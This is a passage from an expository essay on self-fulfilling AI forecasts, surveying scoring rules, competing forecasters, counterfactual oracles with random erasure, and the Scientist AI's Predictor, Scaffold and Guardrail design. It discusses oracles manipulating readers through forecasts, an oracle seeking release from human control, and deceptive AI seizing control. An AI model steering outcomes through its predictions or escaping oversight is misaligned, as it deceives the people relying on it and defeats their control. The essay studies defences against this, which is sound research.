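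Such cases are also typical. If we draw a smooth reaction function R at random from a broad class, with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring. Under squared error, raising a self-consistent forecast p slightly changes the penalty at a rate of (1 − 2p) times the slope of R. That rate is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50 per cent or R is flat there. Otherwise the AI can reduce its penalty by moving its forecast slightly up or down.

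The resulting error can be large. Under squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best-scoring forecast of a yes-or-no event is wrong by at most the steepest slope of R times the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. For a slope of one half, the error can reach 25 percentage points, as it does for a bank with R(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. The self-consistent forecast is 50 per cent, but every forecast has the same expected penalty, 0.25, so the AI could just as well announce zero, and the bank would then have a 25 per cent chance of failing.

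Oesterheld and colleagues also give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are self-consistent. Under squared error, 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected penalty, 0.09. But if the AI announces that a run is certain, the chance of a run is 94.6 per cent under their formula, and the expected penalty falls to 0.054. That is the lowest penalty available, so an AI trained to minimize it would learn to announce that a run is certain.

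Changing the scoring rule helps somewhat when there are only two possible outcomes. If the designers know how steep the reaction function can be, they can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like, but the stakes have to vary enormously with the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. They proved that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors when there are three or more outcomes.

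### Making two forecasters compete

Forecasting what would happen with and without a rescue seemed to avoid the problem for the protected bank, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) explains how the temptation comes back. Suppose an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. If the AI makes a single prediction for these patients, its best-scoring answer is exactly 70 per cent, which is just too low to get them the care.

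Suppose the hospital instead asks for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, and chooses the option that looks safer. It can score only the prediction for that option, since it never learns what would have happened under the other. The AI gets a better score if the patient goes without the extra care, because a 90 per cent risk is easier to predict than a 20 per cent risk. The AI can therefore report the true 90 per cent risk without extra care and falsely claim that the risk with it is even higher. The hospital then withholds the extra care and finds that the prediction it can check was accurate.

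Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two forecasters and pay each one for beating the others. With two of them, each receives

*its own score for the chosen option − its rival's score for the chosen option.*

A forecaster now gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable option, because that raises both scores equally. An agreement to lie would also fail, because either forecaster could gain by breaking it. Suppose both say that the risk is 90 per cent without care and 95 per cent with it. One of them could switch to the true figure of 20 per cent with care. If the hospital acts on the most favourable forecast for each option, it will give the care, and the honest forecaster will score much higher than the other.

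Hudson proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this arrangement, meaning that no forecaster gains by reporting dishonestly if the others are honest, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the option they would prefer if they knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition achieves this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

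Hudson also tested the method in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. A model that learned from its own influence on the decision became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all the actions, and the simulated user soon stopped benefiting from further training. Models trained to compete improved on both measures, and the user kept benefiting. In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Making it compete against a slightly different version of its own forecast removed the manipulation faster than taking away the reward for influence. The simulation was very simple, and Hudson has not yet shown that the method works on real data.

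Competition suits a hospital or a government that chooses from a list of options. It is harder to apply to a bank's depositors, who make thousands of separate decisions and never agreed to follow any rule for choosing between forecasts.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle doesn't require a list of the readers' options. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and wants above all to escape from human control, and at least one of the answers it could give would get people to release it. Its operators could make it safe by always switching it off before anyone read its answer and never rewarding it, but then it would have no reason to give useful answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design works as follows:

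1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. A random process decides whether this is an erasure event, E, which has a small probability.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and its operators switch it off. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the value of F is known, and pays the oracle according to how close it was.

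The reward is I_E × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, I_E is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times its expected score given erasure. An erased answer can't affect F, so the oracle does best by giving E(F | E), the expected value of F given erasure.

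The oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers, because its reward is already fixed at zero whenever anyone reads its answer. An answer that would persuade people to release it doesn't help either, since the oracle can be rewarded only when nobody sees the answer. This reasoning depends on Armstrong and O'Rourke's stated assumption that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic system.

The automatic system also has to be able to find out the truth without using the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. If nobody tries the treatment after an erasure, the system has nothing to compare the answer with, and the oracle has no reason to answer well. So the operators have to be willing to test treatments without knowing whether the oracle recommended them.

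The operators also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might predict this, and its answer would then describe what happens when people read the second oracle's answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to zero. If people saw them, each company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of whatever the network had predicted. The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For a company that would have made 6 with the prediction hidden, the network learned to predict 6, and the company made 7.8 when that prediction was published. A self-consistent prediction for that company would have been 10.5.

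In their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people can read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a short list of answers that they believe are safe. Its reward still depends on events that its answers can influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking it only questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing. "Will the protected bank fail?" doesn't qualify, because answering "yes" prompts the rescue, and "no" then becomes the better answer.

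### Learning only from hidden answers

The design doesn't require an oracle that tries to maximize reward. A very simple program could forecast bank failures by announcing the share of past banks that failed. If it counts every bank, its announcements affect the record, as they did with retraining. It will settle at 10 per cent for steady banks and hover around 50 per cent for protected ones, and it might settle at 90 per cent for fragile banks because the first one it saw happened to fail.

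Now suppose that the program hides a tenth of its forecasts, chosen at random, and learns only from what happens to those banks. Its forecasts will settle at 5 per cent for steady and fragile banks and 80 per cent for protected ones, whatever happened to the first few banks. This works even if the program has no model of how its forecasts affect banks, because the hidden forecasts don't affect them.

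Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, described the whole proposal as online supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, and the learning is online if new examples keep arriving while people use the model. In this description, an erasure event is just a training episode that the developers chose at random, and they keep the model's output away from people until the episode is over.

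Wei Dai noted that Paul Christiano had described the same idea under another name, "counterfactual oversight". Christiano was addressing the problem that a model's training examples may differ from the cases it meets in use. According to Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the remedy is to check a random subset of real cases, chosen only after the model has acted. The model can't recognize these cases in advance, so it can't behave well on them alone.

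In Christiano's version, the cases chosen for training are a fair sample of all cases. In forecasting, they are a fair sample of the questions but not of the outcomes, because hiding the forecast changes what the depositors and the government do. This difference is deliberate, and most objections to the design start from it.

### The three banks again

As before, suppose that saying nothing about a bank has the same effect as announcing zero.

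| Bank | Counterfactual oracle's answer | Chance of failure once people read it | Self-consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Fragile | 5% | 5% | 5% and 90% |
| Protected | 80% | 10% | None |

The oracle has exactly one answer for each bank. At the fragile bank, its answer is also correct in the actual world, because depositors ignore a forecast of 5 per cent. At the steady bank, its answer is slightly too low. At the protected bank, its answer is very inaccurate but leads to the bank's rescue, whereas the forecasts chosen for accuracy in the previous section could let half of such banks fail.

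The design removes the oracle's incentive to cause harm, but the oracle can still cause harm by accident. Suppose a fragile bank has a 35 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual oracle therefore forecasts 35 per cent. Depositors panic at any forecast of 30 per cent or more, so publishing this one starts a run and raises the chance of failure to 90 per cent.

Someone therefore has to decide whether to publish the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but has no goals. The paper suggests asking a second copy of the AI whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm. The second copy can stop publication but can't alter the answer.

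*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how to make a judgement of that kind cautious. It considers several theories that all fit the evidence, one of which is right. Averaging their estimates of the risk could give a lower figure than the correct theory does. Taking the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible gives an upper limit on the risk, with high probability. Deciding which theories count as plausible is difficult. In the paper's simulations, the settings that included the most theories blocked almost every action, and a publisher that cautious might never release a forecast.

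### "What will I believe tomorrow?"

A question about the future can also be about the person asking it. Suppose the vault's owner, who is 95 per cent confident that the diamond is safe, asks, "How confident will I be tomorrow?" No one but the AI would tell her about the camera. The counterfactual oracle predicts what she will believe if she doesn't read its answer, so it answers 95 per cent, which will still be right if she reads that answer and nothing else.

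But she will probably also ask whether the diamond is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share one erasure event, so the oracle answers all of them about the same world, in which she reads none of the answers. It would then tell her that the diamond has a 2 per cent chance of being safe and that tomorrow she will be 95 per cent confident that it is safe. Reading the first answer makes the second one false, unless she understands the second as "You would have been 95 per cent confident tomorrow if you hadn't read this."

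The oracle's answer may also reveal something she would otherwise learn later. If the guard is going to phone tonight and confess, the oracle will predict that she will have almost no confidence tomorrow. She can infer from that number alone that something has gone wrong, and she may get to the vault before the guard calls.

The split standard and the counterfactual oracle both protect the answer from something that would spoil it. The split standard imagines a different judge, J*, but still asks about the actual world, while the counterfactual oracle asks about an imaginary world in which the reply stays hidden.

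The two worlds are the same in everything already settled when the AI answers. Under both methods, it is correct that the owner believed the diamond was safe when she asked, and that no human has learned the AI's ontology. The methods differ on things the answer can affect. J* had a separate world to describe for each answer the AI might give, and no way to choose between them. There is only one world in which the answer stays hidden, at least once we specify what people see instead. We could therefore combine the two methods by defining the correct answer as J*'s verdict about that world.

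The combination would be useful because the counterfactual oracle has no judge of its own. Its automatic system has to find out how confident the owner is, presumably by asking her, and she may not say what she believes. The problem is worse for the diamond. If the automatic system checks the camera, the oracle will learn to predict what the camera shows and will answer that the diamond is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity over whether a variable represents harm that has occurred or harm that someone has *recorded*. As long as the recording works, the evidence fits both theories. Hiding answers from people does not resolve this ambiguity, so the counterfactual oracle is best suited to events that eventually become obvious, such as a bank failure.

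### The premise is false whenever someone reads the answer

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody learned the answer. A person who asks this and then reads the reply knows that the premise is false, and she knew when she asked that it would be. If the event depends on what she comes to believe, the reply describes a different world from the one she is in.

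Whether this matters depends on who is asking. A depositor at the protected bank who reads "80 per cent" may pay a penalty to withdraw her savings early, although the same forecast has just prompted a rescue that cuts the risk to 10 per cent. Heitzig is right in her case, because she wanted to know the risk she actually faces. But 80 per cent is the correct answer for the government, which asked what would happen if it did nothing. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask an oracle to identify risks want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies.

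A reader who knows the steady bank's reaction function can see "5 per cent" and work out that the true chance is now 7.5 per cent. In practice hardly any depositor knows the function, so most would have to take the published number as it stands. If every depositor did know it and made the correction, their reactions would change the chance again, and repeated corrections would lead them to 10 per cent, the self-consistent forecast that the oracle was designed not to look for.

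Actually erasing some answers also helps only a little. It makes the premise true in those cases, which gives the oracle something definite to predict. Its predictions can be excellent there, but the premise is false whenever someone reads the answer.

Heitzig would let answers influence people, since people consult an oracle to act on what it tells them. He would rather ask about the world in which they read the answer, and have the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

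### What people see when an answer is missing

Erasing a forecast can itself affect how people behave. If an AI publishes a forecast for every bank each Monday and one bank's forecast is missing, depositors may wonder why. Even if everyone knows that the forecast was erased at random, they may behave differently from people who never expected one. The oracle predicts what happens when a forecast goes missing, which isn't quite the same as what would happen if there were no forecasts.

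When an answer is erased, the operators could publish a substitute so that nobody notices it is missing. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, suggest imagining that a simpler oracle, which gives a fixed set of probabilities, replaces the real one. But the substitute then affects the real oracle's answer. Suppose that whenever the protected bank's forecast is erased, the operators publish 50 per cent instead. The government reads this and rescues the bank, which then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, so the oracle learns to forecast 10 per cent. On ordinary days people read that 10 per cent, nobody rescues the bank, and it has an 80 per cent chance of failing. If the operators had published nothing in place of erased forecasts, the oracle would have learned to forecast 80 per cent, which would have prompted a rescue.

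Other oracles cause a related problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer stays hidden but people can still read the other's. Suppose two companies do this for the steady bank, and depositors who can see only one forecast react to it. Each oracle then has to allow for the other's forecast, and both end up at 10 per cent. For fragile banks, both could settle at 90 per cent, each correctly predicting the run that the other's forecast would cause.

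Rubi and Johannes conclude that only self-consistent forecasts are stable when oracles interact like this. The protected bank, which has no self-consistent forecast, seems to be an exception. Suppose one oracle forecasts 80 per cent and the other forecasts 10. When the first answer is hidden, the government sees only 10 per cent and does nothing, so the first oracle is right. When the second is hidden, the government sees 80 per cent and steps in, so the second is right too. Each oracle is always right when its answer is hidden, even though their forecasts contradict each other every week.

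The companies could prevent this by hiding their answers at the same time, but rivals would have to share a random number and trust each other to act on it. A single company can create the same problem. If its staff really want an answer, they may reword an erased question and ask again. The oracle will then learn from a world in which people have read its reply.

### The price of hiding answers

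Rare erasures give the oracle little to learn from. The simple program that counts failures would need about 475 hidden forecasts to estimate a 5 per cent chance of failure with a standard error of one percentage point. If it hides one forecast in a hundred, people would have to ask it about some 47,500 banks. A better oracle would learn from other kinds of evidence and need far fewer hidden forecasts, and its developers could start by training it on historical records. But economies change once people begin reading the oracle's forecasts, and those records come from before then, so it would still need recent erasures to stay accurate.

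Hiding more answers would speed up the learning, but it would also withhold more warnings. Suppose the oracle makes forecasts for 1,000 protected banks and hides ten of them from the government. About eight of those ten banks will fail, whereas about one would have failed if the government had seen the warnings. Medical researchers accept a similar harm when they give some patients a placebo. They can end a trial once they know the treatment works, but a counterfactual oracle needs to hide some answers for as long as it keeps learning.

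The argument that the oracle gains nothing from influence also assumes that it cares only about the current question. If it also cares about its later scores, it may use today's published answer to raise them. For example, it could frighten the government into closing every bank whose future is hard to predict, so that next month's hidden forecasts score higher. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proposal to end each episode with a shutdown is meant to prevent this, but switching a system off doesn't determine what it cares about. Rubi and Johannes think that ordinary training may well produce an oracle that considers each prediction separately, but they say nobody knows how to make this more likely.

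### Imagining the erasure instead

Several researchers have tried to get the benefit of hiding answers without actually hiding them. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, with one copy of the world for the actual world, where people read the answer, and another where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy. Since no path of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. In the design from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the world model the AI uses for planning, so in reality people can read every answer.

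*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes making the erasure an assumption in the question. People would ask the Scientist AI how likely an event is, assuming that its output has no influence, perhaps because someone deletes it immediately. The assumption can be false, but it must be consistent with what the AI has learned. The probability of a bank failure given a deletion is the probability of both divided by the probability of the deletion. If the AI is certain that nobody ever deletes its answers, this means dividing zero by zero, and any answer will seem acceptable. Actually erasing some answers avoids this problem because the probability of a deletion is then above zero.

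Even when the imagined situation is possible, it may be strange. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers asking a predictive model about a world in which people ignore its predictions. People don't usually ignore a powerful predictor, so if they do, something odd has probably happened, such as a deceptive AI having already taken control. The model might then predict what would happen in that world. Because other AI systems could pass on a prediction's influence, the paper recommends imagining a world with no powerful AI. Rubi and Johannes point out that such a world might still produce useful AI safety research, but it would be a poor guide to policies for delaying dangerous AI.

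Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose a different kind of counterfactual question. Heitzig groups their proposal with those that assume a deleted answer, but their questions don't mention deletion. During training, people would ask the AI how likely an event would be *if it were to output q*, for different values of q. For the protected bank, it would reply that the chance of failure is 80 per cent if it outputs 20, and 10 per cent if it outputs 60. These replies make up the reaction function. Heitzig's objection is much weaker here, because once the AI announces one of these numbers, its reply about that number describes the world its readers live in.

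Fornasiere and colleagues regard making such replies accurate as an open problem. People can observe only what happens after the number the AI announces, so they can't directly check what other numbers would have led to. Even an accurate reaction function would not determine which number to announce. For the fragile bank, it would show that 5 per cent and 90 per cent would each come true if announced, and someone would still have to choose between them.

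## Choosing among self-consistent answers, or reporting them as a set

For the fragile bank, forecasts of 5 per cent and 90 per cent are both self-consistent, so whoever chooses which forecast the AI announces also determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

Rubi and Johannes point out that we would like an oracle to pick the forecast that is better for people. But then it has to know what is good for people, and one reason to build an oracle instead of an AI that acts was to avoid teaching it that. Leaving the choice to chance is no safer. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that repeated retraining and prediction markets also reach self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. For the fragile bank, retraining settles at 5 per cent if it starts from a forecast of 20 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it starts from 40 per cent.

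*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives two reasons not to rely on people refusing to act on a forecast of disaster. If people act only on forecasts they like, the model has an incentive to search for predictable futures that *look* good to them. People may also bring about a bad outcome because acting on the forecast is rational for each of them. No depositor wants a bank run, but once the forecast probability is 90 per cent, each does better to withdraw her money before the others do.

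Two papers from 2026 propose ways to keep the AI from making this choice. In one, a separate program makes it by following written rules. In the other, the oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed safety argument for the Scientist AI. LawZero, the nonprofit that released the paper, says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the work addresses the danger that AI systems become goal-directed without their designers intending it. The design separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, the code that decides what to release. The Predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed collection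 of data.

Bengio and colleagues' rules forbid training that favours one Predictor over another because of the effects that its answers have, or might have, on the world. For example, developers can't release two bank forecasters and keep the one with the more accurate record, because its forecasts may have come true by causing bank runs. Developers may still add what happened at the banks to the data for later training, as evidence of how depositors react.

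Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, called consequence-invariance. Training is consequence-invariant if swapping future outcomes, in any way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, makes no difference to how it treats a Predictor.

They illustrate this with a point that moves along a line, one step left or right at a time. If the AI announces a chance between 25 and 75 per cent that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. An AI trying to get the point to +5 could forecast that a step to the right was likely whenever the point was below +5, and that a step to the left was likely whenever it was above. A Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't do this, because it would have to steer the point just as strongly towards −5. But it could still steer the point towards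 zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on the outcomes being interchangeable, as left and right are here, and a bank's failure and survival may not be.

Training might also produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, and the most that training could multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because the harms they have in mind require either many coordinated mistakes or very large ones, but nobody can compute either number directly. One bad forecast can start a bank run, so the argument from coordination is weaker for bank runs than for, say, an AI's slow escape from human control.

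### Choosing by written rules

The Predictor has to answer questions like those Fornasiere and colleagues proposed, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the system announces 90 per cent. If the AI treated its own announcement as evidence, it might reason that it would announce 90 per cent only for a bank in serious trouble, and raise its estimate of failure even if no depositor was listening. Bengio and colleagues require it to treat the announcement as an intervention, as though someone had set the number from outside. The announcement can then change the AI's beliefs about what happens afterwards, but not about how sound the bank's loans already were.

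Each of these questions has one answer, so the Predictor never has to look for a self-consistent forecast. The Scaffold does that, using the Predictor's answers. If several forecasts qualify, it chooses among them by "explicit, audited criteria". One acceptable criterion is a lower predicted probability of a harm the designers have specified. If that harm is the bank's failure, the Scaffold announces 5 per cent for the fragile bank.

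A Guardrail then withholds the forecast if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. Announcing 90 per cent at the fragile bank would raise the odds of failure from 1:19 to 9:1, a 171-fold increase, so any reasonable Guardrail would block it. At the steady bank, announcing 10 per cent slightly more than doubles the odds of failure compared with silence, so a strict Guardrail would withhold it even though it is the only self-consistent forecast.

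The protected bank has no self-consistent forecast. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold can then release the forecast closest to the chance of failure that would result from announcing it. In whole percentages this is 49, which is 31 points below the resulting 80 per cent chance. Announcing 50 would be 40 points too high, because the government would step in and cut the chance to 10 per cent. The rule therefore picks a forecast just too low to trigger the rescue. The Guardrail would allow this forecast, since the bank also has an 80 per cent chance of failing if the AI says nothing. A rule that prioritized preventing harm would announce 50 per cent, a forecast known to be wrong, and save most such banks.

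Writing the criteria down makes this conflict visible, but someone still has to rank them and define the harm. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say humans should make the decision about harm.

The Scaffold may also struggle to find the forecasts it has to choose between. It can try every whole percentage for a single bank, but trying every combination is impractical for thousands of banks that affect each other. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist, or may be PPAD-hard to find, meaning at least as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game.

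### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any discretion it has in choosing between forecasts. He would have the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it no choice. If the answer doesn't affect the event, the set contains a single number, the ordinary forecast.

If we require only that the true chance be somewhere in the set after the oracle announces the set, the oracle still has to choose which set to announce. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets this requirement, and at the fragile bank so do {5%} and {90%}, which don't overlap.

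Heitzig therefore considers what readers might do with the set. Someone who hears "10, 20 or 30 per cent" might settle on 10 and act on that. Let C be the set and f(C) the chance that the event has after the oracle announces C. The set is *strongly self-consistent* if

*C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }.*

A strongly self-consistent set C contains exactly the chances that result when readers adopt each possible part of C. These parts include C itself and the empty set, which stands for a refusal to answer. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the no-information baseline, which is the chance after a refusal.

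A smallest such set always exists, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. To see why, call a set *sealed* if no part of it leads to a chance outside it.

1. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 is sealed, so there is at least one sealed set.
2. Let M contain the numbers that all sealed sets have in common. A part of M is also a part of every sealed set, so the chance it leads to is in all of them, and therefore in M. So M is sealed.
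3. Let N contain just the chances that parts of M lead to. N lies inside M, because M is sealed. Any part of N is also a part of M, so it leads to a chance in N. So N is sealed too.
4. M lies inside every sealed set, including N. Since N also lies inside M, the two are the same, which makes M strongly self-consistent. Every other strongly self-consistent set is sealed, so M lies inside it and is the smallest.

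This method does not require reactions to be continuous, so it gives an answer even for the protected bank. Suppose the government responds to the highest number it reads. With no announcement, the bank has an 80 per cent chance of failing. Announcing "80 per cent" lowers the chance to 10 per cent, and announcing "10 per cent" leaves it at 80. Announcing "10 or 80 per cent" also prompts the rescue and lowers the chance to 10 per cent. The smallest set is therefore {10%, 80%}, which still contains the correct value after it is announced.

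### The founder and her investors

In Heitzig's main example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent are all self-consistent, but 80 is unstable. A slightly lower forecast leads to a still lower chance, and repeatedly correcting the forecast to match ends at 10 per cent. Starting slightly above 80 ends at 90. If the oracle refuses to answer, the chance is 40 per cent. Answering with a range unsettles the founder and moves the chance towards 40 per cent, and wider ranges move it further.

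To find the smallest set, start with nothing and repeatedly collect the chances that every part of the current set would lead to.

| Round | What each part leads to | Set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal → 40% | 40% |
| 2 | Refusal → 40%; "40" → 31% | 31%, 40% |
| 3 | As before, and "31" → 23%; "31 or 40" → 27% | 23%, 27%, 31%, 40% |

Later rounds add numbers closer and closer to 10 per cent. The finished set contains everything from 10 to about 26 per cent and a few numbers up to 40. It never reaches 80 or 90, because the search started below 80 and moved down.

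Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant that starts from the baseline plus all the single self-consistent forecasts, then adds reactions in the same way. For the founder, it produces the whole range from 10 to 90 per cent.

The answer is tidier if it has to be an unbroken range. Heitzig proved a theorem about this case that needs two conditions:

- The chance changes continuously with a single announced number, and announcing a higher number never lowers it.
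- Announcing a range never leads to a chance outside those that the single numbers in it would lead to (no overshoot).

The smallest range then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast reached by announcing the baseline, then announcing the forecast that results, and so on. If the steady bank's depositors meet the second condition, the answer for that bank is "5 to 10 per cent", where 5 is the counterfactual oracle's forecast and 10 is the self-consistent one.

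The start-up meets the first condition but not the second. By Heitzig's formula, any single forecast from 95 to 100 per cent leads to a chance between 93.3 and 95 per cent, but the range "95 to 100" leads to 92.7 per cent because of the pull towards 40. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the founder, though calculating her smallest range directly gives 10 to 40 per cent, the same range the theorem would have given.

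### Does a range help the person asking?

The same formula gives the founder's actual chance of success after each announcement.

| Announcement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Refusal to answer | 40% |
| "10 per cent" | 10% |
| "90 per cent" | 90% |
| "10 to 40 per cent" (smallest range) | 22% |
| "10 to 90 per cent" (even-handed) | 41% |

Both ranges turn out to be correct, but the smallest range cuts the founder's chance almost in half compared with a refusal, while the even-handed one leaves it almost unchanged. This is no objection to Heitzig's theorem, because he wants to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence. Still, her chance differs by 19 percentage points between his two rules, and he leaves open which is better.

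"10 to 90 per cent" also sounds as if the oracle knows very little, even though it may know exactly how everyone would react. The founder would learn more from "90 per cent if you and your investors all expect success, and 10 per cent if you all expect failure", because she could then try to convince the investors.

A range is more useful to someone who only needs to compare a risk with a limit. Heitzig suggests that a guardrail could use a range for the probability of harm and then release a forecast, withhold it, or defer the decision.

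If depositors at the fragile bank respond to the highest number they read, the smallest set is {5%}. The even-handed set is {5%, 90%}, but announcing it does real damage by starting the run.

### How the choice comes back

The answer can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose the founder reacted to single numbers as before, but the no-overshoot condition held. The smallest range would then be 10 to 79 per cent with a baseline of 79 per cent, but 81 to 90 per cent with a baseline of 81.

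Whoever words the refusal could determine which range the founder gets, because "No forecast is available today" might worry investors more than a notice about maintenance. Similarly, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that the timing, scale and interface of an early deployment may influence which equilibrium a society settles into, and that the effects can be permanent.

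Heitzig considers and rejects a range that runs from the baseline to the *nearest* stable forecast. With a baseline of 70 per cent, the range would be "70 to 90". But if everyone acted on the 70 per cent figure, the chance would be 67 per cent, which is outside the range.

The designers also have to decide which kinds of set to allow. At the protected bank, the smallest set is {10%, 80%}, but the smallest range runs from 10% to 80%. A depositor who reads the range might take 45% as a fair guess, although no announcement would lead to that. These decisions are much easier to audit than an AI's choice of forecast, since people make them once and in advance, but people could still make them with a particular outcome in mind.

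### Reactions to answers nobody gave

Both proposals depend on knowing what would happen after announcements that the oracle never makes. Heitzig lists this as an open question, since each event shows the reaction to only one answer. His procedure may also require estimating a great many reactions. The set can have up to 4 numbers after three rounds, 16 after four and 65,536 after five, and every part of it needs its own estimate. Allowing only ranges with whole percentages reduces the number of possible answers to 5,151.

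Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which the AI's forecasts affect the outcome and adding the results to its data. They also assume that the future follows the same causal laws as the past, so earlier bank runs are evidence about later ones. This evidence might show roughly how depositors respond to bad news, but it is less likely to show whether they will panic at a forecast of 28 per cent or 32 per cent. The most direct test would be to announce a forecast of 90 per cent at a healthy bank, which could itself cause a run.

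Mistakes about unused answers can also go unnoticed. Suppose the Predictor wrongly predicts that announcing 5 per cent at the fragile bank would lead to a 40 per cent chance of failure. Then 90 per cent looks like the only self-consistent forecast. If the Guardrail doesn't stop the Scaffold from announcing it, the bank will probably fail as predicted, and nobody will learn that 5 per cent would have been correct. Hudson found the same problem in a hospital that could check only the prediction for the treatment it chose. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any motive for the Predictor to lie in this way, but an honest mistake would do the same damage.

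Strong self-consistency also assumes that all readers believe the same part of the answer. If the founder believes the 90 and her investors believe the 10, f doesn't give a chance for that case, and the true chance might be outside the set.

### What the idealized judge would accept

The idealized judge, J*, knows how people would react to every possible answer. At the fragile bank, she would accept either 5 per cent or 90 per cent as correct, because each is true in the world where the AI announces it. The Scaffold's rule picks the safer of these two correct answers. At the protected bank, she would call the Scaffold's answer of 49 per cent wrong.

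She would also accept "10 to 40 per cent" as a true answer for the founder, although she knows that the chance after this announcement is 22 per cent. The oracle couldn't have improved the answer by announcing "22 per cent" instead, because that would have lowered the chance to about 17 per cent.

But she might object that the set always includes the baseline, which is the chance if the oracle had refused to answer. At the steady bank, depositors who read "5 to 10 per cent" and believe the lowest number still raise the chance of failure to 7.5 per cent. The part of the range below 7.5 therefore describes a world in which nobody got an answer. Heitzig made the same complaint about the counterfactual oracle. J* could shorten the range to "7.5 to 10 per cent", but depositors who read that would raise the chance to at least 8.75 per cent. If she kept removing the numbers that no reader could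 bring about, the range would shrink towards the self-consistent forecast of 10 per cent.
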